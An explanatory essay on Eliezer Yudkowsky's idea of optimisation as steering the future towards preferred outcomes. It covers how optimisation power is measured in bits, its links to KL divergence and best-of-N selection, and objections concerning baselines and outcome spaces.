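# Optimisation as steering the future towards preferred outcomes

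## Outcomes, preferences and the origin of the idea

Optimisation, in a sense that the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a series of essays in 2008, means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The word covers a chess player trying to win, a firm designing a car and, in Yudkowsky's usage, natural selection. His everyday example, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on at each junction, but knows before getting in that the car will end up at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city, even though the route would be different.

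Most predictions start from the present state and calculate forwards, as when astronomers work out where the planets will be from where they are now. Sometimes there is a short cut, so that if a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, we can tell it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same rule also gives the face at minute 37. By contrast, the visitor can predict where the drive will end without being able to predict the steps along the way, or even knowing where it starts. This prediction rests on knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it and knows the roads.

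Steering means acting to reach the same destination even when circumstances change the route. A driver who finds one road closed takes another. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought he had made too much of this. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Engineers have a theory of such devices and find nothing mysterious in them. The commenter had a point, and it supports Yudkowsky's choice of words. He found "intelligence" too narrow for these cases and preferred "optimisation process", meaning anything, with or without a mind, that reliably brings about outcomes ranked higher in some ordering.

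### Outcomes, rankings and probabilities

To describe something as steering the future, we need a set of ways things could turn out, called the outcome space. A crude outcome space for the drive has three members: the visitor reaches the airport in time, reaches it late, or ends up elsewhere in the city. A finer one would record the minute of arrival and the petrol burned. Whoever describes the case chooses the level of detail.

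A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. Its basic relation is "at least as good as", from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives "strictly better than" and "equal to". X is strictly better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, and the two are equal if each is at least as good as the other. The ordering is complete if, for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

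Real people do not always meet these conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Others may have circular preferences, like the encyclopedia's stamp collector, who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. A circular ranking does not order outcomes from worse to better, so nothing can steer towards outcomes higher in the ranking. Yudkowsky applied this to biology in *Optimization* (2008), saying that if one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third and the third displaces the first, the churning does not count as optimisation.

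An ordering shows which outcomes are preferred, but not by how much. Suppose the friend can take a slow road, which guarantees a late arrival, or a motorway, which gives an even chance of catching the flight or ending up elsewhere in the city. The ranking of the three outcomes is not enough to decide between the roads. A utility function is, because it gives each outcome a number that also expresses strength of preference. If catching the flight is worth 1, arriving late 0.2 and ending up elsewhere 0, the motorway has an average value of 0.5 and is the better choice. If another flight leaves an hour later, arriving late might be worth 0.8, which would make the slow road the better choice even though the ranking has not changed.

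The zero and the unit of such numbers are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 100 and adding 50 turns 1, 0.2 and 0 into 150, 70 and 50, and the motorway still scores higher, by 100 to 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that temperature behaves in the same way. The difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as that between 27°C and 29°C, but 40°C is not twice as hot as 20°C in any useful sense.

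The other ingredient is a baseline probability distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimisation in question. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky described it as a prior measure of the "unoptimized probabilities". A later essay, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), uses a default distribution, which can represent what we expect if we do not act or if we take some default action. The choice of baseline can make a great difference. The visitor might catch the flight once in a thousand attempts if the friend had no skill and rolled a die at every junction, but perhaps nine times in ten if the friend were absent and the visitor called a taxi.

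Logarithms make small probabilities easier to handle. An event of probability p has an improbability of −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. A probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/8 is three bits, one in a thousand is about ten and one in a million about twenty. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Yudkowsky defines the optimisation power of a process as the improbability, in bits, of the baseline doing at least as well as the process did. By this measure, the friend has about ten bits of optimisation power against the die-roller and 0.15 against the taxi.

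### Two real cases and a fictional one

*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky reached the idea. In 2002 he was writing about how evolution had produced human general intelligence. He thought of evolution and human intelligence as opposites, because natural selection is blind and tries everything out in reality, while a person looks ahead and tries things out in imagination. Emil Gilliam, who read a draft, remarked that Yudkowsky's view of artificial intelligence looked much like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand while they were building it. He later saw that reply as the same kind of mistake as believing that a flying machine needs feathers.

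A science-fiction story that he never showed readers led Yudkowsky beyond the dichotomy. In the story, a physical effect worked across time: an event C had to happen, so an earlier event B had to happen, and so did the still earlier A that led to B. Nobody planned the sequence, and it did not evolve. He had already described a similar device, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects its sensors to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads when tossed. The pump filters histories without having beliefs about coins or making plans. It can also fail, because if the requested outcome is unlikely enough, the time machine will break before that outcome occurs.

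The pump can also shift the odds without fixing the result. Set it to reset 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails. Heads then survives with a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails with a weight of 0.5 × 0.99, so odds of 1:1 become 99:1 in favour of tails. A standard measure of how far the pump has moved the coin is the KL divergence, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q it is

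KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each outcome's probability has grown or shrunk, weighted by the new probabilities. For the coin this gives 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5), or about 0.92 bits. A pump that does nothing scores zero, and one that always forces tails scores exactly one bit. The KL divergence depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With P and Q exchanged, going from the fair coin to the skewed one, it comes to 2.33 bits.

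Yudkowsky had seen only a contrast when he compared human intelligence with natural selection. The fictional device had neither the foresight of human intelligence nor the heredity of natural selection, so he had to look for what all three had in common. He concluded that each is a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

He was unsure even of the year this happened. It was probably before May 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the benevolent superintelligence he hoped to see, and discussed steering humanity into narrow slices of the future. *Optimization*, published on 13 September 2008, stated the idea compactly and included a measure.

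"Squeezing the future" was a deliberate departure from the usual wording. The AI researcher Shane Legg had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, and many definitions by people in the field refer to solving problems or achieving goals. Yudkowsky objected in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a goal is a mental object, that electrons have none, and that a person who imagines a goal also imagines somebody who wants it. That person may then ask whether other goals would be better, whether the system is wise enough to judge between them, and whether it will realise that its programmers meant something else. These questions don't apply to an Outcome Pump, which resets until tails comes up, whether or not there is any point in getting tails.

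Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 AI design would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity in the process. He had missed this for six years, which he blamed on his habit of thinking about minds instead of about what a physical process does to its future.

### Narrow regions and preferred regions

Dropping the word "goal" creates a problem, because confining outcomes to a small region does not by itself imply a preference for that region. Yudkowsky's slogan combines the claim that outcomes end up in a small part of the outcome space with the claim that this part ranks high in an ordering. Either claim can be true without the other, but the Outcome Pump makes the difference easy to miss because its owner specifies the region and presumably likes it.

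A coin that always lands heads has a very narrow range of outcomes. Yudkowsky used it in *Measuring Optimization Power* as a case where saying that the coin "wants" to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed a harder case, a pinball. As with the drive to the airport, nobody can predict the ball's path but everybody knows where it will end up, in this case the hole at the bottom. Other readers thought the difference lay in how we know the outcome. The ball's fall is the sum of local steps, so someone who knew the odds at every bumper could work out the result from those odds alone. Knowing the odds on each move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would not be enough to show that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to. A driver will also head away from the airport to reach a motorway, whereas water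 under gravity never flows uphill a little so that it can run downhill a lot later.

The KL divergence is relevant only to the first claim. It is 0.92 bits for a pump that favours heads at 99:1 and for one that favours tails at the same odds, regardless of which outcome the pump's owner wanted.

An outcome can also rank high in someone's preferences without belonging to a narrow set of outcomes. A traveller content to be anywhere in the city will be satisfied after almost any drive, including the die-roller's, even if nobody steered. A similar objection applies to the suggestion, also from the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, that nature optimises for entropy. Another reader replied that someone who is 99.9999% sure of landing in a class containing 99.9999% of all states knows nothing.

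Optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense requires both that the outcome falls in a narrow region and that this region ranks high in the preference ordering of the process doing the steering. That ordering need not be anyone else's. A kidnapper who drives the visitor to a warehouse may steer as well as the friend. There must also be some evidence for the ordering besides the result itself, because one can write down a ranking that puts any narrow region on top. An exchange in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* illustrates the problem. A reader called Roko described a program that switches a toy universe between state A and state B for ever. He argued that it maximises no utility function, since it keeps leaving whichever state ranks higher. Legg asked why one should not give a value of 1 to the alternating pattern and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that if whole histories may count as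 outcomes, every agent trivially maximises something. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky guards against this by saying that there is no benefit in crediting a system with preferences unless doing so helps to predict what will happen.

### The mathematician's sense of the word

In mathematics and computing, optimisation means finding the maximum or minimum of a stated function. A textbook account, also titled *Optimization*, defines a problem by its variables and their permitted values, an objective function that gives a number to every complete choice of values, and a criterion, usually to make that number as large or as small as possible. Its example is exam timetabling at the University of British Columbia, which in one term had to fit exams for 30,000 students in 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots and 274 rooms. No timetable could avoid clashes for every student, so the scheduling system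 capped them at 30 per section and, within that and other fixed rules, tried to minimise a weighted combination of nuisances such as back-to-back exams.

The global optimum is the best possible timetable. A program that works by small changes may stop at a local optimum, a timetable that no small change improves, and may have no way to check whether a better one exists.

Someone has to write that function down before the search begins, and even a perfect answer changes nothing until the university adopts the timetable. Steering, by contrast, means affecting what happens in the world, and the ordering may not be written down anywhere. Biologists, for example, infer what natural selection favours from what survives. Steering also comes in degrees, and the result need not be the best possible. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Some arrangements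 of those atoms would make a faster, safer or more economical car, so the Corolla is not optimal. But it is still heavily optimised, because nearly all the other arrangements would not make a vehicle of any kind, and even shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would almost always stop it working.

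## How optimisation is measured in bits

To score an outcome by Yudkowsky's method, rank everything that could have happened from worst to best. Take the outcome that did happen, and add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good, including that one and any ties. The total is the chance of doing so well without the optimisation, and the score in bits is minus its base-two logarithm. For an outcome x and baseline probabilities p,

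OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), where the sum runs over every outcome y at least as good as x.

For a continuous range of outcomes, such as arrival times, an integral replaces the sum. If all the outcomes are equally likely, adding their probabilities amounts to counting them, which is how *Optimization* first presented the method. Choosing the baseline is a separate problem, so the examples here take it as known.

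Suppose there are eight equally likely states and no ties.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability of doing as well | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

No outcome scores below zero. Moving from the second-best state to the best adds one bit, while moving from the seventh to the sixth adds less than a quarter of a bit. These gaps depend on how rare the outcomes are, not on how strongly anyone prefers them, though some rival measures try to include strength of preference. Ties lower the score, so if the top four states were all equally good, reaching any of them would score 1 bit.

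Most actions leave some doubt about what will happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore defines the power of an action as its expected score, which is the average of the bits for each outcome, weighted by the probability that the action brings it about. The bits for each outcome are still calculated from the baseline probabilities. An action that gives an even chance of the best state and the fourth best has a power of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits. An action that changes nothing leaves all eight states equally likely, so its power is the average of the last column, 1.09 bits. The reason this is above zero is easier to see with a continuous range of outcomes.

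### Large scores and the Toyota Corolla

Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so going from twenty bits to forty shrinks it from about one in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) to about one in a trillion. Real achievements go far beyond forty bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters would come nowhere near producing a play to match Shakespeare's. A hundred letters picked at random from the alphabet have about a 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴¹ chance of spelling out even one particular line, which corresponds to 470 bits.

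The Toyota Corolla is harder to score, but we can estimate a lower limit. Yudkowsky imagines trying one random arrangement of its atoms in every Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). He says this would take many ages of the universe to produce a wheeled wagon, let alone an internal combustion engine. The universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck intervals old, or roughly 2²⁰², so if he is right, even the wagon represents more than 200 bits of optimisation. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for the car, and Yudkowsky admits that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal problems. He treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

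The Corolla isn't optimal, since the same atoms could make better cars, but this hardly affects its score. The better cars count as "at least as good", so they enlarge the target. If there were a million of them for every arrangement exactly as good as the Corolla, including them would make the target about a million times larger and lower the Corolla's score by only about 20 bits out of several hundred.

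An outcome is optimal if nothing ranks above it, even if reaching it takes little optimisation. Someone who wants a coin to show heads and turns it to heads has reached the best possible outcome, but scores only 1 bit. The Corolla's designers didn't produce the best possible car, but they scored far more bits because a much smaller fraction of the possible outcomes were at least as good as theirs.

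### Adding up separate problems

Scores for independent problems add. If a process reaches the top quarter of outcomes in one problem and the top eighth in another, it scores 2 bits and 3 bits. The baseline chance of doing as well in both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. We can therefore score a game of chess without considering unrelated events.

The rule holds only if "at least as good" means at least as good on both problems. Suppose two problems each have eight states, worth 0 to 7 points, and a process gets 6 points on the first and 7 on the second. Of the 64 possible pairs of results, only (6, 7) and (7, 7) are at least as good on both problems, which gives the expected 5 bits. But if the process is trying to maximise total points, (7, 6) is just as good as (6, 7), so three pairs qualify and the total drops to 4.4 bits. Keeping the sum exact therefore requires an incomplete ordering,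 in which neither (6, 7) nor (7, 6) is at least as good as the other.

The problems must also be independent under the baseline. If two coins always land the same way, getting heads on both is worth 1 bit, even though each head would be worth 1 bit on its own.

### The best of N random draws

One of the simplest ways to optimise is to try N possibilities at random and keep the best. How many bits should this earn?

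A single random draw from a continuous range with no ties scores about 1.44 bits on average, even with no selection. The score is −log₂ u, where u is the baseline probability of doing at least as well as that draw. Half of all draws land in the top half, a thousandth land in the top thousandth, and so on, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of getting at least b bits by luck is therefore 2⁻ᵇ. This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is exactly 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

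With N draws, we want the average of the highest score among them. Sheffield, in *18.600*, a probability course at MIT, poses the equivalent question of how long it takes for N radioactive particles to decay. Suppose each lasts a minute on average. While all N remain, the average wait for the first decay is 1/N of a minute. A particle that has survived so far has the same prospects as a new one, so the wait for the next decay averages 1/(N−1) of a minute, then 1/(N−2), and finally a full minute for the last particle. The last particle to go corresponds to the best draw. Adding the waits gives the Nth harmonic number,

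H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For N = 1,000 the harmonic number is 7.49, so the expected score is 10.8 bits.

That is an average over many runs. *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (Boucheron and Thomas, 2012) uses a representation found by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, which also gives the spread. With scores in nats, the variance of the highest score in N draws is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N². For a thousand draws, the standard deviation is about 1.85 bits, so one run may easily score 9 bits and the next 12, although both used the same procedure.

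Another way to measure the selection is to ask how far it has shifted the probabilities. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, published in 2022, uses the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one as its measure of "how much optimization we have done". For the best of N draws from a continuous range, this is

ln N − (N−1)/N nats.

To derive the formula, let v be the share of the baseline that an outcome beats. All N draws fall below v with probability vᴺ, so selecting the best multiplies the probability density at v by N × vᴺ⁻¹. This makes the best outcomes N times as likely and poor ones very unlikely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, which is ln N plus N−1 times the average of ln v. For the winning draw, the average of ln v is −1/N, which gives the formula. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language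 Models*, proves the result using the same exponential variables that gave the harmonic number.

| Draws | Average score (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 18.49 |

The two measures both grow with the logarithm of N, but the average score is always higher. A case from OpenAI helps explain why. Suppose we keep drawing until an outcome lands in a chosen set, instead of fixing the number of draws. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's baseline probability. If the set is the top thousandth of outcomes, the divergence is 9.97 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's formula gives for an outcome at the threshold. But the outcomes that pass are spread across the top thousandth and nearly all of them beat the threshold, so their average score is 1.44 bits higher, or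 11.41. Yudkowsky's formula scores each outcome by where it landed, so luck within the set adds to the score.

This matters little for a car that scores hundreds of bits, but a lot for small scores. Someone who claims 1.5 bits of optimisation from a single result has done about as well as chance. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested subtracting the average score the new distribution would get if it were its own baseline, which is 1.44 bits for any continuous distribution. After this correction, a single random draw scores zero on average, the best of a thousand draws scores 9.36 bits, and drawing until something lands in the top thousandth scores 9.97 bits, which matches the KL divergence.

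#### When there are only a few possible outcomes

Developers of language models often use best-of-N selection, in which they draw N responses to the same prompt and keep the one that a reward function rates highest. Several papers gave ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence for this procedure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite.

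Their example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other, so it is like tossing a coin and preferring heads. The chance of at least one head in N tosses is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. As N grows, the KL divergence approaches 1 bit and never exceeds it, whereas the formula increases without limit and gives 8.5 bits for a thousand tosses. Yudkowsky's score also never exceeds 1 bit, because heads is worth 1 bit however many tosses it took.

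The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ nats if no response has a probability greater than δ. For a thousand draws, the error is at most about 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above five in a billion. That condition may well hold for long responses, but not for one-word answers.

#### Results and effort

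Each extra bit of optimisation from random draws requires roughly twice as many draws. OpenAI calculates that a KL divergence of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, would take about 60,000 draws. It says that it usually uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model towards higher rewards, when it wants more optimisation than best-of-N can provide.

Yudkowsky's score is the same whether a process finds an outcome on the first attempt or after 60,000. One reader of *Optimization* objected that by this standard the best algorithm will usually be an exhaustive search, which is true if one ignores the resources used. In the same essay, Yudkowsky kept optimisation power as a measure of the result and suggested measuring intelligence, which he called "efficient optimization", by dividing that power by the resources used. On this view natural selection is powerful but stupid, because human engineers use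 far less time and material. He did not say how to combine time, energy and materials into a single unit.

### Scores as evidence

*Measuring Optimization Power* also interprets the score as how surprised someone would be by so good an outcome if they believed no optimisation process was at work. The probability of getting b bits or more by luck is at most 2⁻ᵇ. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence for processes that produce them.

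Audiences often told him that this sounded like the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agreed that it wouldn't, but he thought creationists were wrong to assume that random shaking is the only alternative to a designer. Natural selection is also an optimisation process, because it accumulates helpful chance mutations over billions of years. A rabbit is therefore evidence of some kind of optimisation process.

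A more serious problem, raised by a commenter, is that the score is like a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. To judge whether an optimiser was present, we should compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do so well only once in 1,024 attempts. Similarly, a weak chess move by someone who might be a grandmaster may be better than most random moves and still suggest that the player isn't one.

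The commenter's logic is right. The score measures how badly chance explains the outcome, but we also need to know what an optimiser would have done. Knowing this rarely changes the conclusion when the score is in the hundreds of bits and we have no reason to expect an even higher score, but it can reverse the conclusion when the score is 5 or 10 bits.

### The switch and the photon

The score is also closely related to entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. For n equally likely states the entropy is log₂ n bits, so the eight-state example starts with 3 bits. Someone who learns only that the result was one of the best two states still has 1 bit of uncertainty. The reduction of 2 bits equals the score of the second-best state. Yudkowsky calls this quantity the negentropy (entropy with the sign reversed) of the system relative to a preference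 ordering.

The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Yudkowsky's measure faces no such restriction, and he illustrates the difference with a switch that saves the world if it is at 1 and destroys it if it is at 0. Nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and by the second law that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat radiated into space. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but people care enormously about the switch and not at all about the photon, so by their preference ordering things have improved by one bit. Yudkowsky thinks this is "pretty much what life is all about": living things put the variables they care about in order and push the disorder into variables they don't care about.

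If people cared about every variable equally, he argues, the second law would make optimisation impossible. For example, suppose the waste heat is a single variable that starts at 0, and forcing the switch to 1 transfers the switch's old, unknown value to the waste heat. Someone cares equally about having the switch at 1 and keeping the waste heat at 0. Before the operation, the waste heat is certainly right and the switch has an even chance of being right. Afterwards, those chances are swapped. Both before and after, there is a 50% chance that both are right and a 50% chance that only one is. Forcing the switch has therefore achieved nothing by this person's ordering, although it would have saved the world for anyone who ignored the heat.

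The model depends on the person wanting the waste heat to stay as it was. If they preferred it at 1, the operation would help. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, without proof, about "maxentropy preferences", which have no order for a process to exploit. The model does show that optimisation usually needs somewhere to put disorder where nobody minds it.

### Where the comparison with entropy fails

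If a coin toss decides which of two systems we have, and the two have no states in common, the entropy of the mixture is the average of their entropies plus one bit for the coin. Optimisation power does not follow this rule, because uncertainty about the result should not raise the score. For example, an action might have an even chance of reaching the best of the eight states, worth 3 bits, or the fourth best, worth 1 bit. The average is 2 bits, and adding one bit would give 3, the same score as an action certain to reach the best state. That cannot be right, because the first action ends up somewhere worse half the time.

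Leaving out the extra bit gives 2 bits, the expected score defined earlier. This average is usable, but it is a poor guide to which action is better. The gamble now scores the same as reaching the second-best state for certain. Suppose the best of the eight states has a utility of ten trillion and the others have utilities from 0 to 6. The gamble is worth about five trillion on average, and the second-best state is worth 6. If the second-best state's utility rises to ten trillion minus one, the certain result is worth almost twice as much as the gamble. Both options still score 2 bits, because the ranking of the states has not changed.

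The comparison may be unfair, because the list of outcomes contains only certainties, not gambles. But if we add every possible gamble over the eight states, rank them all by average utility and spread the baseline probability evenly over them, being certain of the best state gets an infinite score. It is a single point among infinitely many, and nothing else is as good, so the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good is zero.

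Averaging now gives absurd results. If a gamble reaches the best state with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise ends in the worst, the average score of its two possible results is infinite, even though nearly every other gamble is better. Excluding perfect certainty does not solve the problem, because gambles sufficiently close to it have arbitrarily high scores.

So the score of a gamble depends on whether the outcome space included gambles. This is awkward for anyone who thinks probabilities describe what somebody doesn't know. On that view, an even chance of two states is not another way the world could turn out, so listing it as one should not change how much optimisation took place.

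## What the number depends on: the outcome space, the baseline and the inferred preferences

An optimisation score depends on which outcomes the measurer counts as possible, and gambles are an extreme case of this difficulty. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave the example of an agent that has to print a non-negative whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. The agent prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the agent could have printed any of 10¹⁰ numbers, and treating them as equally likely gives it a score of 33.2 bits. With room for twenty digits, the score doubles to 66.4 bits, although printing 0 is no harder than before.

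Armstrong took the idea from Tim Tyler, a regular critic of the measure, who had asked for the smallest prime above a million. The answer, 1,000,003, scores 29.9 bits if the permitted answers stop at a billion and 39.9 bits if they stop at a trillion. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same point about programs that compress the human genome. Searching programs of up to ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching programs of up to one gigabyte, because the good ones are short. But if every program counts equally, the larger space adds 72 billion bits to the score.

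Some outcome spaces have no limit. If the aim is to name as large a number as possible, infinitely many numbers are larger than a million and only finitely many are smaller. Counting outcomes therefore gives both a million and a trillion a score of zero.

### Comparing processes on one space

Another commenter suggested comparing processes only when they work on the same space, which partly answers the printer example. Suppose a second agent settles for 999, which a thousand numbers equal or beat. It scores 23.3 bits on the ten-digit printer and 56.5 on the twenty-digit one. The first agent scores 10 bits more on either printer, but that makes its score 43% higher on the ten-digit printer and only 18% higher on the twenty-digit one. Because the ratio depends on the size of the printer, a process with twice as many bits as another isn't necessarily twice as powerful.

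Even the gap between the two agents' scores stays the same only if the added outcomes are worse than anything either agent achieves. If the ten-digit printer can also print tenths, there are ten times as many numbers in total and about ten times as many that are at least as good as 999. The score of the second agent, which prints 999, hardly changes, but the score of the first agent, which prints 0, rises by 3.3 bits because still only one number is as good as 0.

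A better answer is to give outcomes unequal weights. Suppose that without the agent the printer would produce a one-digit number half the time, a two-digit number a quarter of the time and so on, with numbers of the same length equally likely. Zero then has a probability of 1/20 and scores 4.3 bits on either printer. This is a crude version of a simplicity prior, in which an outcome's probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. Such a prior also works for infinite spaces, since the probabilities still add up to 1.

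Using probabilities also solves a problem raised in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Someone could add a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break. If every outcome counted equally, anything that preferred the laws to hold would then look like an extremely powerful optimiser. A sensible baseline gives these added outcomes almost no probability, so they barely affect the measure. Most of the difficulty with the outcome space therefore becomes a question of where the baseline probabilities come from.

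### A world without the optimiser

The obvious baseline is what would have happened if the system had not existed. Armstrong concluded that using this baseline requires a coarse description of outcomes, which ignores differences such as whether the world contains the system. A complete description would include that fact, so the eight states we call equally likely would all be states of a world without the system. With the system present, seven of them may be impossible because it would have prevented them. To say that the system reached the second-best of the eight, we have to treat a world that contains it and a world that doesn't as the same state.

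Matching the worlds with and without the optimiser is easy for a simple machine. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the owner of a tidying robot thinks there is only a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room will be tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. "Tidy" and "untidy" describe the room without mentioning the robot, so they can be applied to both worlds. Matching is harder if the owner also minds the robot's noise or the space it takes up, and harder still for natural selection, since it is unclear what a world without it should contain in place of animals and plants.

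The same commenter suggested that anyone uneasy about imaginary worlds could run a controlled experiment. They would set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set it up again and record what happens without it. This works in principle but takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an untended room tidies itself less than once in 2,048 times, we would have to watch about 6,100 rooms and see none tidy themselves. The number of trials doubles with each further bit, so no experiment could confirm the hundreds of bits in a Toyota Corolla.

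Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different objection using the drive to the airport. To score the friend's driving, we compare it with a car that turns at random at each junction. But the visitor expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To construct the baseline, the visitor must forget that the friend is trying to get there while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to work out what to forget. He therefore regards the measure as a check on agents we have already located, not as a way of finding them.

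In practice we often know where the agent is, but we still have to decide what stays in the world when we remove it. A commenter on *Optimization* said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might be able to build a motor vehicle, while on a desert island he could build a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. If the baseline removes only him, the junkyard stays, and the measure doesn't credit him with the work that went into its engines and gearboxes. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" instead of optimisers. Building a nuclear power station, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers.

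People also tend to use their own abilities as a baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that a solution obvious to humans seems probable to them, so they give little credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to. He thought people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing machines with what a village idiot finds obvious, rather than with a random number generator, which is a much lower baseline.

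### Does full knowledge make optimisation vanish?

Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, disliked using probabilities at all. If optimisation is a matter of improbable results, he argued, then learning how a system works should make its results less optimised. A programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to say that it isn't optimising.

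Alex Altair, who also works on the theory of optimisation, replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimiser, not how surprised the programmer is. A person who knows about the robot expects a tidy room, but can still work out that a tidy room would be very unlikely without it.

Baker objected that it would be strange to define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the score measures optimisation but does not define it. He compared it to length, which shows how much of an object there is, though nobody defines an object as a thing with length. He defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering.

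Altair's reply defeats the original objection, as the robot example shows. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy, and lowers the chance of a tidy room from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12, so more knowledge makes the robot look more powerful. But if the owner knew exactly what would happen without the robot, the baseline would contain a single outcome. The robot would then score zero if it did no better than that outcome and infinity if it did any better. A finite score above zero therefore requires either some uncertainty about what would happen without the optimiser or a world that is itself random. Two people who know different things about the room can correctly give the same robot different scores.

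### Achievement and ability

Even if everyone agrees on the outcomes and the baseline, the score measures what a system achieved in its circumstances, which may be a poor guide to its abilities. Armstrong noted that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who becomes more powerful than Einstein by learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Another commenter described a vastly intelligent AI that scores nothing because it can't steer anything from a computer with no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to.

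Armstrong did not consider this a flaw in the measure, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is. The economist Robin Hanson asked what would then distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as a number of bits in one domain. By that definition, being good only at spending money does not make the village idiot with the password intelligent.

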